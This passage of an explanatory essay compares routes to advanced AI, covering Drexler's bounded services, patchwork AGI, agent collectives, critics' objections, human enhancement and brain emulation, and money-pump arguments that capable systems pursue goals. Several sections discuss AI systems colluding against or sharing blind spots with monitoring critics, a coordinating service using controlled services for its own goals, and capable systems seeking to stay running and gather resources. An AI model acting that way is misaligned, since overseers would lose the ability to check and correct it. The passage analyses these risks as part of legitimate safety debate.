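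In his newsletter issue *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, finds much of the 2026 essay sensible, especially the idea of building institutions to direct AI before it becomes more powerful. He also describes how several research agents read thousands of papers for him while he hiked. The agents had bounded assignments, as Drexler recommends. But Clark was already planning to add "lieutenant agents" that would hand out tasks while he slept, so he would be delegating the job of assigning work too.

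### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a predecessor, but they argue mainly from cost. A frontier model, one of the most capable available, is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often buy something cheaper that is good enough. Even if frontier models become much less expensive, specialised models may still be slightly cheaper. Developers also create specialists as a side effect when they add scaffolding for one field, because steps that help an agent with that field's problems may make it worse at others.

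In a market of specialised agents, an orchestrator like the one in the financial-report example needs to know which agent has which skill. Standard protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, make it easier for agents to find and use outside skills. General intelligence could build up gradually as more agents join such a network, or appear suddenly when someone introduces an orchestrator that is much better at dividing tasks and matching them to agents. Nobody could test for this exhaustively in advance, because a hundred agents can form 4,950 pairs, before counting larger groups.

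How quickly general intelligence emerges from a network of AI agents also depends on how easily businesses can adopt them. Tomašev and colleagues compare agents to electricity and information technology, which at first lowered measured productivity while firms reorganised, and brought large gains only later. If agents remain awkward to install, the network will stay sparse and general intelligence will take longer to emerge. But the network could become complex faster than anyone can build safeguards for it if common standards make installation much easier.

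The services in Drexler's model exist because clients asked for them, and people choose among the plans. The patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe could instead emerge from trade between agents without anyone intending it. Drexler values separate parts because people can test and check each one. Tomašev and colleagues worry that harmful behaviour could arise from interactions between parts that each passed their tests, and that there could be too many contributors to establish who was responsible. They suggest keeping markets for agents apart from the open internet and real financial systems, and having people verify what the agents produce before it takes effect outside those markets.

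Tomašev and colleagues would judge how close a network has come to patchwork AGI by tracking the most complex tasks that the best groups of agents can complete and how quickly new partnerships produce new abilities. They would also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information and might serve as lasting "intelligence cores". If patchwork AGI has no clear moment of arrival, the growth rate of these measures may be more informative than any fixed threshold.

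The hypothesis depends on individual agents remaining uneven in their abilities. Tomašev and colleagues report that most models can't reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. That limit quickly went out of date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, lists among AI's achievements converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Once a single agent can search, read filings and analyse the figures itself, the financial-report network adds no ability, and businesses will keep it only if it is cheaper or faster.

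### A plural intelligence explosion

An "intelligence explosion" usually means a rapid rise in machine intelligence as AI improves AI. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the common picture of one mind raising itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They argue that the great leaps in intelligence so far came from new forms of social organisation. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy, yet the system as a whole worked. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and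 eventually trillions.

Evans and Agüera y Arcas draw their experimental evidence from inside individual models. They took part in a study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers found that these steps resembled a debate among several perspectives that questioned and checked one another. When they strengthened this conversational pattern, they found that it helped explain the models' advantage on hard problems. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only accurate answers also made models' reasoning more conversational.

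This is evidence that disagreement improves reasoning, but it is weak evidence about how many systems there will be, because the whole debate takes place within one model, which could then act on the conclusion as a single agent. The historical argument has a similar gap. Nobody could enlarge or copy a human brain, so people had to organise themselves to solve harder problems. AI developers can organise their systems too, but they can also build a larger model or copy the one they have.

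Drexler describes services and objects to thinking of AI systems as creatures, whereas Evans and colleagues imagine a society of minds. Their agents persist over time, split into copies to work on parts of a problem and then recombine the results. People also belong to this society, often in "centaur" teams in which one person directs many agents or one AI serves many people.

The two proposals are most alike in their approach to oversight. Evans and colleagues want institutions with fixed roles, like a court, which can function whoever the judge and attorneys are. For example, an AI working for a labour department might audit a company's hiring algorithm. Drexler's critics and monitors do the same job within a single project.

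### Agent collectives as one of four routes

Genewein and colleagues ask how AI might develop after it reaches human level. They define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and describe four routes to it. The table adds what each route would mean for the number of AI systems.

| Route | How it would work | Main uncertainty | One system or many? |
|---|---|---|---|
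| Scaling | More computing power, more data and larger models | How far extra scale improves abilities | Either one larger model or many more copies |
| New methods | Designs or training methods very different from today's | Breakthroughs are hard to predict | Depends on the method |
| Agent collectives | Many AGI agents work together in organisations or markets | How abilities emerge in large groups | Many, possibly acting as one |
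| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up research on AI | Progress could explode or soon level off | Either, since the research could involve services or an agent |

The routes may run in parallel, and progress on one could speed up the others. For instance, better research tools could lead to a new training method, and developers could then use larger computing budgets to run millions of copies of the resulting model. Genewein and colleagues accept that a collective could grow out of a market for AI services, as in Drexler's account, but developers could also design one deliberately. Its members, unlike those of a patchwork AGI, would already be AGI agents. Central control might also work better than it does among people, because an AI chief executive could communicate directly with every worker and would need fewer layers of management.

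They take large collectives seriously because of a rough calculation. They estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times, investment in hardware 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about three times. Together, these multiply effective computing power by roughly 11 each year, which they round down to ten. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. For every AI instance that people can run today, they could then run more instances than there are human beings.

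The calculation gives reason to expect many systems, but doesn't show that they would be specialised. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's collectives is often superficial, since the members may be copies of one general model with different instructions. Such groups often do better because their members work in parallel, which would help even if they all had the same skills. A million copies working on separate tasks would fit Drexler's model if each had a bounded job, but would count as a unified agent if they shared a lasting goal.

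### Whether people would stop at services

Some of Drexler's critics agree with much of his account of the near future. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times, wrote in *Comments on CAIS* that he was broadly sympathetic to one of its central claims, that AI services would be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. These critics disagree with Drexler mainly about what happens afterwards.

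People may want agents even if services can do all the work. In his 2019 report, Drexler expects someone to build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, partly because so many people want to see AGI realised. He adds that agents built to make as much money as possible would pose particularly difficult problems. Even if services met every practical need in an economy, they might not satisfy an owner who wants to grow rich without supervising anything. Cotton-Barratt lists important questions that Drexler says little about, and the first is in what circumstances people would want agents.

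Drexler's main safeguard depends on very capable services arriving first, so that people can use them to build strong defences before any dangerous agent exists. When Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the 2019 report on the forum LessWrong, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked why people wouldn't combine those services into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as they could. Shah replied that the training methods of the time produced systems that optimised over limited periods, so an agent with very long-term plans might require a further breakthrough.

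A long delay now looks less likely, because Drexler himself has accepted that language models may make general agents easier to build. He also argued that defenders would start with far more resources than any new agent. That could still be true, but they would have less time to prepare.

### Performance and oversight

Ngo's central objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He used writing his own critique as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he couldn't see how to divide that work between a service that understood the ideas and another that wrote the essay.

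Shah raised a related objection from the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task end to end had usually outperformed systems assembled from separately designed parts. He therefore expected services to come first but a unified agent to do better at most tasks once someone could build one.

Drexler answers that developers can use end-to-end training to produce individual services. A fully general system would perform many tasks for many purposes, so developers would have no single goal to train it for. Language models have since provided some support for both sides. Training on one very broad task, predicting text, produced abilities in many fields, much as Ngo and Shah would expect. Companies still adapt the resulting models to particular roles, as Drexler predicted. Only measurements of cost and performance can establish how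 much is gained or lost by dividing the labour.

Efficiency could also push people out of the process. Ngo argued that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice. As people leave, the services could merge into one system that makes the decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. The 2019 report nevertheless predicts that senior decision-makers will keep their authority, because giving it up would bring them growing risks for shrinking benefits. That is plausible for a head of government, but less so for a manager whose competitors have already automated the same job.

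The service that coordinates the others raises a further difficulty. It would need broad knowledge of the world to combine them for unfamiliar tasks, and it might have to follow complex plans for a long time. If it had goals of its own, it could use every service under its control to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services as well, in which case the disagreement is again about how much this would reduce performance.

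Limits on a planner don't limit the effects of its plan. In Dai's cancer example, a service could finish its work on time and still produce a plan for a cure that would kill everyone. In the flood project, a planner might work for an hour and recommend a barrier that damages the coast for fifty years. Protection has to come from critics and the people who choose the plan, and competition gives companies a reason to spend less on both.

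Drexler's 2026 essay relies heavily on the critics. Planners and critics with opposing roles would have trouble cooperating towards a shared improper goal, especially if developers train them differently and restrict their communication. But even without colluding, a planner and critics that are copies of the same foundation model may overlook the same flaw in a design because they learned from the same data. A city could reduce that risk by using critics from several developers, but it would have to pay for them, and those developers may have trained their models on much of the same text.

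## The case for enhanced and emulated human minds

In Drexler's flood project, a city council makes the final choice, so the outcome depends partly on how well people can judge machine advice that draws on more knowledge than they have. Supporters of human enhancement want to improve that judgment. Some hope enhanced people, or digital copies of people, will do much of the work that others expect from superintelligent machines.

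Much of the appeal of enhanced humans and faithful emulations is that they would start with ordinary human motives. Developers who train a machine agent have to find out afterwards what goals, if any, the training produced. Enhanced and emulated people could still do great harm, but societies have long experience of dealing with human ambition. The main difficulty is that each route would take a long time to develop, and money can shorten that time only so far.

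### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection adds genetic testing to in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A computer then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants, as estimated from large samples of people. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score. The procedure doesn't alter any DNA, so the couple could have had the same child by chance.

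The expected gain from choosing the best of *n* embryos is a product of two terms:

expected gain = selection intensity for *n* embryos × spread of predicted scores among siblings

Selection intensity is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws beats the average draw. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so each extra embryo adds less than the one before. The spread depends on how well the score predicts the trait. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, and the genetic variance among full siblings is about half the variance in the population. If a score explains a share *R*² of the variation in IQ, then:

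spread among siblings = 15 × √(*R*²/2)

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated the gain in IQ in the ideal case. They assumed that predicted IQ would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos, which would be true if the genetic score used for prediction explained half of all variation in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would then raise the child's expected IQ by 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

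Real scores explain much less. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that common genetic variants account for about a third of the variation in measured intelligence, which limits the gain from any score based on them to about 9 points. The best score available in 2016 would have added about 3 points. *Gene discovery and polygenic prediction* (Lee, Wedow and colleagues, 2018) used data from 1.1 million people to build scores that explained 7 to 10% of the variation in cognitive performance. Putting these figures into the formula gives the following gains.

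| Predictor | Share of variation explained | Spread among siblings | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | 50% | 7.5 points | 11.5 points |
| All common variants | 33% | 6.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Scores from 2018 | 7–10% | 2.8–3.4 points | 4.3–5.2 points |
| Best score of 2016 | about 3.5% | 2.0 points | 3.1 points |

Even the figures in the lower rows are optimistic. Scores usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, because some of the genetic associations reflect the homes people grew up in. Also, few couples have ten healthy embryos to choose from. Gwern puts the median at around five, and not all of those survive freezing, implant and reach birth. When he modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients, using the 2016 score, the expected gain fell to 0.39 of a point in one group and 0.68 in the other.

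A small rise in average IQ can still greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports about 96,000 IVF births in the United States in 2023, or 2.6% of all births. If each of those babies gained five points, the number who would eventually score above 145 would rise from about 130 to about 370, assuming IQ follows a normal curve. But about 5,000 of the babies born in the country each year would already score that high, so the national total would grow by only about 5%. That fits Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects over the next fifty years.

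Much larger gains would require far more embryos. If scientists could turn skin cells into eggs, a couple might choose from hundreds. With the ideal predictor, choosing the best of a hundred would gain about 19 points. Another proposal is iterated embryo selection, in which a laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into new eggs and sperm, combine them, and select again. Repeating this would accumulate gains over many generations without anyone growing up in between. Gwern judged that making eggs from skin cells was more than five years away and iterated embryo selection more than ten, and warned that nobody could forecast the latter with confidence.

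Simple embryo selection needs no further invention, and Gwern dates the first birth after selection on several traits to mid-2020. The long delay comes from waiting for the children to grow up. A child conceived at the start of 2027 will turn 18 in 2045 and, on an ordinary academic path, finish a doctorate in the early 2050s. A prodigy might contribute sooner, but the shortest plausible lead time is still nearly twenty years.

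### Editing embryos

Selection can only choose among genetic variants the parents already carry, but editing could add others. In the usual scheme, a laboratory injects an egg with sperm and CRISPR, a molecular tool that finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts it. The cell repairs the cut, ideally by copying a template the scientists supply. If the edit occurs before the first cell divides, every cell in the body inherits it, including those that later produce eggs or sperm.

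Cells often repair the DNA badly. They may insert or delete letters, fail to use the template or lose a whole chromosome. Newer methods called base and prime editing avoid cutting both strands of DNA. Undark cites a study in which prime editing in ordinary body cells reduced unwanted insertions and deletions to fewer than one in 500 edits.

Editing an embryo can also cause mosaicism, in which CRISPR changes some cells but misses others or changes them differently. Clinicians can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those may show no errors even if other cells have them. According to a 2020 report by the US National Academies and the Royal Society, it is "difficult to envision" a test that could check every cell before pregnancy.

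Intelligence is a particularly difficult target for gene editing. Polygenic scores identify variants that tend to accompany high IQ scores, but editing requires knowing which variants cause them, and researchers mostly don't. Each variant also has a tiny effect. If an average edit added a fifth of a point, raising IQ by 15 points would take 75 edits. Even at an error rate of one in 500 per edit, a cell would then have about a 14% chance of at least one unwanted change. Gwern, writing when the methods were cruder, thought laboratories could make only a few distinct edits at once.

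Companies have nevertheless shown new interest since 2025. That June, about a hundred scientists, entrepreneurs and prospective parents met in Berkeley to discuss reproductive technology. Max Berry, a biologist who spoke there, argued that editing had little medical use, since nearly all couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can avoid doing so by screening embryos. He concluded that the only real purpose of editing was enhancement. Most of the companies, however, say their aim is to prevent disease.

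In August 2025 a New York startup, Manhattan Genomics, outlined a plan to work on mice, monkeys and human cells before human embryos (Michigan Public, 2025). It soon closed, as did Bootstrap Bio in California, which had promoted genes for intelligence. Both companies cited internal conflict and money problems, according to a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics, which was testing its repair technology on cells by September 2026 (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*). Another startup, Preventive, has considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

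*Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that academic researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, which is the best time to avoid mosaicism because there is only one cell to change.

The law remains a large obstacle. Every year for about a decade, Congress has used a rider on federal spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. This effectively makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one in the United States, and many other countries ban it too. In May 2025, three industry and scientific bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year worldwide ban, as the Center for Genetics and Society reports in *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*.

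Estimates of how long the technology will take vary widely. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that a well-funded team could probably implant an edited embryo abroad within 12 to 24 months. The fertility specialist Paula Amato, who later became an adviser to Preventive, put clinical use three to five years away. The three bodies that want a ban think it will take much more than a decade just to understand the risks. Berry's figure is for a first attempt, which might change a single gene. Even if he were right, and the edits did raise intelligence, the child would still have to grow up, so the shortest lead time is again about twenty years.

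### Brain interfaces and the speed of thought

Brain implants could help adults who are alive now. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the brain, and software translates the activity of nearby neurons into words or movements. With a speech implant, the patient tries to talk, a neural network estimates the intended sounds from the firing of neurons that control the mouth, and a language model picks the most likely words.

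Brain implants have helped some patients communicate and control computers. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz et al., 2023) describes a system that let a woman with the nerve disease ALS communicate at 62 words a minute, though it got about a quarter of the words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar et al., 2024) reports about 97% accuracy for a man with the same disease, who conversed at roughly 32 words a minute. The company Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient could control a cursor at 8 bits per second, while its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. By September 2025 it had implanted its device in 12 people.

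A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. English is predictable enough that each letter carries about one bit, so 62 words a minute is about 5 bits per second before subtracting mistakes. The best of these implants therefore bring patients close to what healthy people achieve with their hands, but none yet lets a healthy person communicate faster than by typing.

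A faster channel also probably wouldn't help people think. *The unbearable slowness of being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) compared the information rates of many human activities, from typing to playing computer games, and found that they cluster around 10 bits per second. The senses take in about a billion bits per second. If these estimates are right, the senses already supply far more information than the brain can use, and the bottleneck is the brain's own processing.

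Amdahl's law, the rule that Gwern used to argue for agents, can also be used to estimate how much a faster interface would help a person. Suppose a scientist spends a fifth of the working day typing and does no other useful thinking during that time. An interface that made typing instantaneous would speed up the work by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, which would be valuable but wouldn't make anyone superintelligent.

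An interface might do more by changing how the brain processes information. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, recorded the activity that accompanied successful memories in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. When they stimulated each patient's hippocampus with a matching pattern, recall improved by about a third. This is better evidence for enhancement than any typing speed, but the study had few patients, many of them had impaired memories, and it tested memory for pictures, which is very different from the ability to invent a theory.

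Bostrom's objection to implants, that they carry surgical risks and compete with healthy eyes and ears, therefore still applies. The trials enrol people who have lost speech or movement, for whom the benefits can justify an operation. To enhance healthy people, developers would first have to find a worthwhile effect and then run years of safety trials. Ten years would be an optimistic guess for this work, and such an effect may not exist.

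### Whether a person and an AI beat the better partner

People can also work with AI without surgery, and hundreds of millions already do, so this route has no lead time. Researchers can test how well it works by comparing the scores of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. If the pair scores higher than the person alone, the AI has enhanced the person. If the pair also scores higher than the AI alone, the person still adds something the AI lacks.

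Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two average scores. On average, human-AI pairs scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, a medium to large gain, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two partners working alone.

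The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the person alone. When the AI was better, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments included in the analysis shows both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
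| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. People judging hotel reviews did little better than chance, so they presumably could not reliably tell when to overrule the machine.

The type of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options. They gained 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing, but that gain came from only 34 comparisons and could have been due to chance. In nearly all the experiments, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned each partner a separate part of the job in advance, and they produced too few results to settle whether that works better.

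Better training for the human partner might improve the pair's performance. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten had told participants the correct answer after each case. Without this feedback, people have little chance to learn in which cases the AI is reliable. Where the AI explained its advice, pairs scored 0.31 below the better partner without feedback and 0.30 above it with feedback, though the uncertainty range for the second estimate includes zero. No study varied only the feedback, so the difference could also reflect the kinds of tasks researchers chose.

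For forecasting, the split by relative strength is the more important finding. All the experiments predate the best current models, which outperform most people at many more tasks. If the pattern holds, human partners will help with fewer and fewer tasks, as happened in advanced chess. Feedback might slow that decline but cannot give a person knowledge that the AI lacks. The analysis excludes any job that either the person or the AI can't do at all alone, because there would be no score to compare. Long scientific projects may be such jobs, and people may remain useful in them for longer. People will also still be needed to say what people want.

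### How brain emulation would work

Unlike the methods discussed so far, which start with a living person, brain emulation would start with a dead one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes as the original brain, at some chosen level of detail.

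A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if a user asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer would either recall the event or find no memory of it. This difference matters to anyone who wants to trust a digital copy because they trusted the original.

The procedure that Bostrom outlined involves three kinds of work.

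An electron microscope can show every connection between neurons only if the brain is cut into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, technicians embed the tissue in a gel and swell it so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the connections. It can also show which proteins are present, and these influence how strongly one neuron affects another.

**Reconstruction.** Software aligns the images and traces each neuron through thousands of slices, and people correct its errors. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

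**Simulation.** Programmers then turn the map into a set of equations. In one of the simplest versions, each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold:

neuron *j* fires if the sum over its inputs *i* of *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> × (activity of *i*) exceeds its threshold

A connectome shows which connections exist but does not directly give the weights *w*, the thresholds or the rules by which they change as the animal learns. Researchers have to infer these from the anatomy or measure them in living animals, and then compare the model's activity and behaviour with those of the real animal.

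### From a wiring map to a working brain

The amount of work grows enormously with the size of the brain.

| Animal | Neurons | Best wiring map | State of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, several individuals | Basic crawling in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole adult brain, male and female | Predict activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
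| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Detailed pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex, about a millionth of the brain | Very simplified networks approaching human scale |

The worm shows that emulating the brains in this table is not simply a matter of scale. White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after about fifteen years of tracing neurons by hand. Forty years later, nobody has a convincing emulation. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a virtual worm crawl, but its programmers had measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to use others from different species. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, senses its surroundings and reproduces the animal's zigzag path towards food, but unlike real worms, it does not learn.

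One reason is that neurons don't send all their signals through direct connections. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Randi and colleagues, who activated the worm's neurons with light and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that act on neurons they aren't connected to. These chemicals include neuropeptides, of which the worm has more than 300 kinds, about one for every neuron.

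Recording the living brain is the other difficulty. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best worm recordings cover about half, usually for minutes at a time. Several sets of weights might reproduce a short recording equally well but behave differently in a new situation. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict brain activity about 20 seconds ahead. That is a simulation by the definition above, because the networks learned patterns of activity without reproducing their causes.

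Zanichelli and colleagues are still optimistic about small brains. A summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists fruit flies, bees and small fish as animals whose brains researchers could plausibly capture in full within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. Earlier failures are also weaker evidence about future attempts than they seem. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain and missed several of its goals, according to an online guide to the report. At that time, scientists had no complete map of even an insect's brain.

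The most sceptical recent assessment is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a LessWrong memo whose author used an AI model for many of the rough calculations. It separates the problem of how a neuron responds to its inputs from that of how it changes its connections. The response takes milliseconds or seconds and follows physics that scientists understand fairly well, while the changes take hours or days and depend on genes, hormones, sleep and the production of new proteins.

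Most existing models leave out the rules by which connections change with learning. An emulation built on such a model would have fixed connections, so it might hold a sensible conversation for a few minutes but could form no lasting memories. Slightly wrong learning rules might do worse but subtler damage. The memo compares the likely result to long-term drug use, in which a person remains recognisable while their moods, learning and personality drift. That drift could remove the main advantage of a project that depends on copying a trusted person's motives.

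### What a human emulation would cost

Brain scanning is still far from the scale needed to emulate a human mind. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging all the neurons in a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger. According to the memo, scanning one at the speed of current electron microscopes would take 190,000 microscope-years and cost roughly $100 billion.

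Expansion microscopy could greatly reduce this. The memo's estimate falls to 16,000 microscope-years and a few billion dollars with faster optics, which engineers have built but not yet combined with fine enough resolution. AI may remove most of the cost of correction. But someone still has to fix, cut, stain and photograph a physical brain. This destroys the original, so they could not go back to record an important molecule they had missed, and they would want to succeed with mice first.

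The memo estimates that running one emulation at normal human speed would also take 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its connections in memory. The world's AI computing power is expected to equal about 40 million of these chips at the end of 2026, enough for about 2,000 emulations at 20,000 chips each. Bostrom's example of an emulation writing a doctoral thesis in an afternoon looks remote on these figures, because running ten thousand times faster than a brain would take roughly 45 to 150 million chips for the arithmetic alone.

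Those numbers will improve with better chips and algorithms. Even so, the first emulations would probably compete poorly with AI systems, which can serve many users from far less hardware. Early emulation would more likely provide one very expensive emulated worker than a large number of them.

Experts therefore expect a long wait. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away. Very capable AI could shorten this by designing the experiments, tracing the neurons and working out the learning rules. According to the memo, even with such AI, the physical steps would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year.

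### Enhancing people before building superintelligence

Some people who fear AI see enhancement as a way to survive it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the group behind the Berkeley meeting, told Undark that AI is "pretty likely to completely destroy the world". He hopes a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of preventing this. The argument is roughly that making superintelligent AI safe is a hard intellectual problem that today's researchers may not be able to solve. More capable people would have better odds, and would perhaps be quicker to see when a plan was failing. Since a mistake might be permanent, it would be wise to produce those people before building superintelligent AI.

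If a laboratory could emulate a few trusted and brilliant researchers, the emulations might work on safety around the clock, in as many copies as the hardware allowed. Zanichelli and colleagues also mention the hope that AI based on the human brain's design would be easier to align with human values.

Enhanced people would not all work on safety. Many would be drawn to AI development because it is well paid and fascinating, and Bostrom expected smarter people to bring machine superintelligence sooner. Enhancement helps only if it improves caution and foresight more than it improves the ability to build dangerous systems. Supporters can reply that the most capable people would understand the danger best, but many of today's leading AI developers say they understand it and still continue to develop AI.

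The more common objection is that there isn't time. The memo predicts AGI within twenty years and probably within five to ten, before any child conceived today could finish a scientific education. It also argues that spending much more on emulation now wouldn't help greatly, because a billion dollars would not remove the need for a long series of experiments, each building on the last.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also favour making people smarter, accept this and call for an international halt to advanced AI development. A halt would change the argument, but embryo selection would need one of at least about twenty years, and closer to thirty to produce trained researchers. Governments would have to maintain it through several changes of leadership while cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms made a secret project easier to run. A halt of a year or two would not help this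 plan, whatever its other effects.

A weaker case for embryo selection doesn't require a halt to AI development. AI progress might stall on its own, or the most dangerous period might come later than most people now expect. Parents who used embryo selection in 2027 would then have produced, at modest cost, a slightly more capable generation by the time it was needed. This may be worthwhile as insurance, but the gains available from today's polygenic scores are so small that it would help little.

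A much shorter pause could help emulation, as long as it came after AI could do most of the research. If developers stopped then for a year or two, the AI might produce a working copy of a human mind before anyone built something more powerful. But they would be relying on that AI to decide which details of the brain mattered and to report honestly whether the copy was faithful. They would already have to trust it with much of the problem they wanted the emulated researchers to solve.

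## Theoretical arguments that high capability brings goal pursuit

An emulated person would have goals copied along with the rest of the brain, whereas a trained AI system might have none. Companies have commercial reasons to build agents, but some theorists argue that a sufficiently capable system will come to pursue goals regardless of what its developers wanted. They reason that inconsistent preferences waste money and opportunities, so a very capable system will have consistent ones. They add that almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay running and gather resources.

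*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a guide to disagreements in the field, calls the general idea "convergent rationality" and lists it as an open question. People who use the idea sometimes disagree about whether it is a mathematical result, a human way of describing machines, or just another name for the commercial incentive.

### How a money pump works

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes. Between two cups that differ by one lump, she prefers the one with less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. So if cups A, B and C have one, two and three lumps, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

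Suppose she will pay a dollar to swap her cup for one she prefers. She starts with A, swaps it for C, then swaps C for B and B for A. She now has the cup she started with and is three dollars poorer, and the café can repeat this until she runs out of money. Philosophers call this a money pump. An AI system that bought supplies for a company could have the same flaw if it compared each pair of suppliers on a different feature.

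A customer who saw all the offers coming could escape this version by refusing one of them. Gustafsson therefore arranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help. The drinker holds A, and the café makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. Keep A and pay a dollar.
2. Swap A for B, free.
3. Swap A for C, free.

She reasons backwards from the third offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first, she is choosing between paying a dollar to keep A and ending up with B. She prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so she pays, even though she could have kept A for free by declining all three offers.

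This is a good argument against preferences that go round in circles. Maximising expected utility requires much more than avoiding circles, however.

### From consistency to a utility function

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns choices between lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It sets four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- **Completeness.** For any lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
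- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after someone mixes both with the same chance of Z.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

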